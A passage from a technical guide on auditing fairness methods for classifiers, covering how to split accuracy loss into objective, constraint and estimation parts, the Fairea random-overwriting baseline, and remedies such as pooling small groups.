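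Each rate should be reported with its sample size. The Ontario model identified 12 of the 18 successful students in the "unknown gender" category, a true positive rate of 67%, but with so few students the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 84%. Rerun baselines, like those in Tomar's audit, similarly show how much uncertainty there is across a whole set of comparisons. Tomar used these lessons to list nine things that a fairness audit should report, and says no existing standard covers three of them: which methods produced identical predictions, how often the conclusion changes when the audit is rerun, and which group is worst off.

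### Splitting the loss into three parts

Once the checks have ruled out mistakes, the developer can measure how much each remaining cause contributes, using four versions of the same model. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will return within a month, and 20% of them do. It applies equalized odds across six groups, using a routine that maximises balanced accuracy.

| Version | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
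|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 5% | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| One threshold for everyone, tuned for balanced accuracy | 75% | 25% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Equalized odds, on the fitting data | 70% | 30% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Equalized odds, on new data | 68% | 33% | 67.2% | 67.5% |

The difference between each row and the next isolates one cause.

| Source of the change | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
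|---|---|---|
| Objective | −9.0 | +7.5 |
| Fairness constraint | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Estimation | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Total | −16.8 | 0.0 |

More than half of the 16.8-point loss in accuracy comes from the change of objective, and the hospital could have caused that part without any fairness method by lowering the threshold for everyone. Balanced accuracy is the same at the end as at the start because the constraint and the estimation error together removed all of the 7.5 points that the better threshold had gained. A hospital that compared only the starting and final balanced accuracy would wrongly conclude that fairness had not reduced it.

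The change of objective is a loss only if the hospital cares about plain accuracy. If missing a returning patient is four times as bad as calling one who would have stayed well, balanced accuracy is the right measure at this base rate, and the first step is an improvement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ranked 17 methods, including variants of the same routine, and their results suggest that the choice of measure often matters this much. When set to equalize true positive rates, AIF360's reject option routine, which searches for the best balanced accuracy, had an average rank of 2 on that measure but 11 on plain accuracy.

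The example assumes that the first two versions perform equally well on the fitting data and on new data. If they don't, the two samples differ in difficulty, and the developer should subtract that difference from the loss attributed to estimation. Results on fitting data are also usually too good, so the calculation slightly understates the accuracy lost to the constraint and slightly overstates the accuracy lost to estimation. Fitting the method again on half of the sample helps to separate the two losses. If accuracy on new data falls noticeably, a larger sample would probably raise it.

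If the routine uses only labels, it helps to add a row for the results of a score-based version on the fitting data, just before the row for the label-based version. The difference between the two rows is the accuracy lost by discarding the scores.

### Fairea: comparison with random overwriting

The decomposition explains why accuracy fell but doesn't show whether the fairness gained was worth the loss. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a fairness method should, at minimum, do better than randomly replacing some of the model's predictions with a constant label.

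Random replacement always closes the gap eventually, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has equal selection rates and equal error rates. Suppose the original model has accuracy a and gap g, and the constant label is right for a share c of people. If the developer overwrites a random share m of the predictions, then on average

accuracy = (1 − m) × a + m × c

gap = (1 − m) × g

Both change in proportion to m, so on a graph of accuracy against the gap, the results form a straight line from the original model to the constant prediction. Fairea estimates this line by overwriting 10% of predictions, 20%, and so on up to 100%, and averaging over many repetitions. The constant is normally the more common label, which gives the most accurate baseline. The results published with Fairea's code also include overwriting with the other label and with random labels.

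A method's result then falls into one of five regions.

| | Gap narrows | Gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Win-win | Inverted trade-off |
| Accuracy falls | Good trade-off if above the line, poor if below it | Lose-lose |

Established fairness methods often failed. Hort and colleagues tested 12 of them and found that 15% of results had a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the baseline, while another 34% were lose-lose, with both lower accuracy and a wider fairness gap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues extended the test to 17 methods and more measures, and found that 25% of results were lose-lose. Reweighing did best, with a win-win or good trade-off in 77% of cases. The version of calibrated equalized odds that equalizes a weighted sum of both error rates did so in only 13% of cases, and 68% of its results were lose-lose.

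Some of these failures occurred because the test measured a different gap from the one the method was set to reduce. When reject option classification was set to equalize selection rates, the selection-rate gap and accuracy both got worse in only 1.3% of results, but the error-rate gap and accuracy both got worse in 22.6%. Both studies used small benchmark datasets and fairly simple models, so their failure rates may not apply to a bank or hospital today. The test is still easy to run. It gives these figures for three of the Ontario results when applied to their published rates.

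| Ontario method | Gap in selection rates | Accuracy | Accuracy from random overwriting at the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option, favouring domestic students | 16 to 8.6 points | 84% | 79% |
| Bias-score flipping, women and men | 10.8 to 4.9 points | 79% | 78% |
| Quantile thresholds for residency | 16 to 3.4 points | 64% | 76% |

The quantile thresholds clearly fail the test. The college could have closed the gap just as far, with 12 points more accuracy, by predicting success for a random 79% of students and keeping the model's predictions for the rest. Bias-score flipping narrowly passes, even though it removed almost two thirds of flagged students from the advisors' list. The baseline has the same fault, because overwriting predictions with "success" also removes students from the list. A method that passes the test may therefore still be unacceptable, and the college would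 need the error profiles to see the harm.

Fairea is not suited to evaluating gaps in accuracy between groups. If the groups' base rates differ, a constant prediction is wrong more often in one group than in another, so overwriting predictions with a constant may widen the gap. The test is also harder to pass when one outcome is much more common than the other, because a constant prediction is then quite accurate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on the bank data, which are the most unbalanced. For any dataset, a more demanding standard is the frontier that Cruz and Hardt traced by applying group-specific thresholds to the most accurate scores.

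### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gap widened | Correct the choice of group or favourable label |
| The routine received only labels | Use scores |
| The objective causes most of the loss | Weight errors by the harm they do |
| The constraint causes most of the loss | Allow a small gap, or collect better data on the weakest group |
| Estimation causes most of the loss | Pool small groups, or fit on more data |
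| Random overwriting does as well | Drop the method |

Scores are the best starting point if the vendor or model can supply them, because a routine that has only labels cannot find the most accurate group thresholds. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) also covers decisions where the institution cannot use a person's group, either because the law forbids it or because the records are missing.

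If the constraint lowers accuracy too much, the developer can try several tolerances and plot the accuracy of each on new data. The documentation for Lale, a library that includes AIF360's reject option routine, lists the limits on the gap between groups as settings the user can change. A limit of two points makes little sense when the sample is only large enough to measure the gap to within five. But a wider tolerance leaves some people worse off, so the institution should decide how large a gap it can justify before it sees how much accuracy each tolerance preserves.

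Pooling reduces the influence of small samples. The simplest way is to merge a small group with a large one, but the small group then gets a threshold that may not suit it. A compromise is to combine the group's results with everyone else's. For the 18 successful Ontario students of unknown gender, the developer could add 50 imaginary students with the 95% true positive rate typical of the others. The group's estimated true positive rate would rise from 67% to about 88%, and a method that equalizes rates would have much less need to change everyone else's predictions.

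Pooling would be a mistake if the model performs badly for this group, as it probably does here. In *Fairness Theatre*, the confidence interval for this category was entirely below those for women and men under three of the six methods. Pooling would make the fitted thresholds more stable but hide the shortfall, so the college should keep reporting the group's own rate and try to obtain more records.

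The developer can retrain the model with half of the weakest group's records to find out whether that group needs more records or different information. If the group's ROC curve drops, the model is still learning from additional cases, and more of them should help. If the curve hardly moves, the model has probably learned all it can from the existing features, and the institution needs different information about each person, such as rent payments for applicants with no credit history.

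A method that does no better than random overwriting on new data is not worth keeping. No single replacement is reliably better. In the comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, even the most successful method gave the best trade-off in only 30% of cases, so the institution has to test alternatives on its own data. For healthcare, *FAIR-CARE* (2025) provides a freely available, automated way to do this. It covers 12 fairness techniques, six kinds of model and 11 fairness measures.

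One alternative is to change decisions only for the disadvantaged group. Chen, Li and colleagues tried this with MirrorFair, a recent method that combines the predictions of two models, one trained on the original data and one on a version with altered group membership. The disadvantaged group gained, and the other group's results didn't change. Overall accuracy was about the same as when MirrorFair adjusted everyone's predictions, and the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher on average. A lender could probably fund the extra approvals, but a hospital with a fixed number of appointments would have to add more or take them from other patients.
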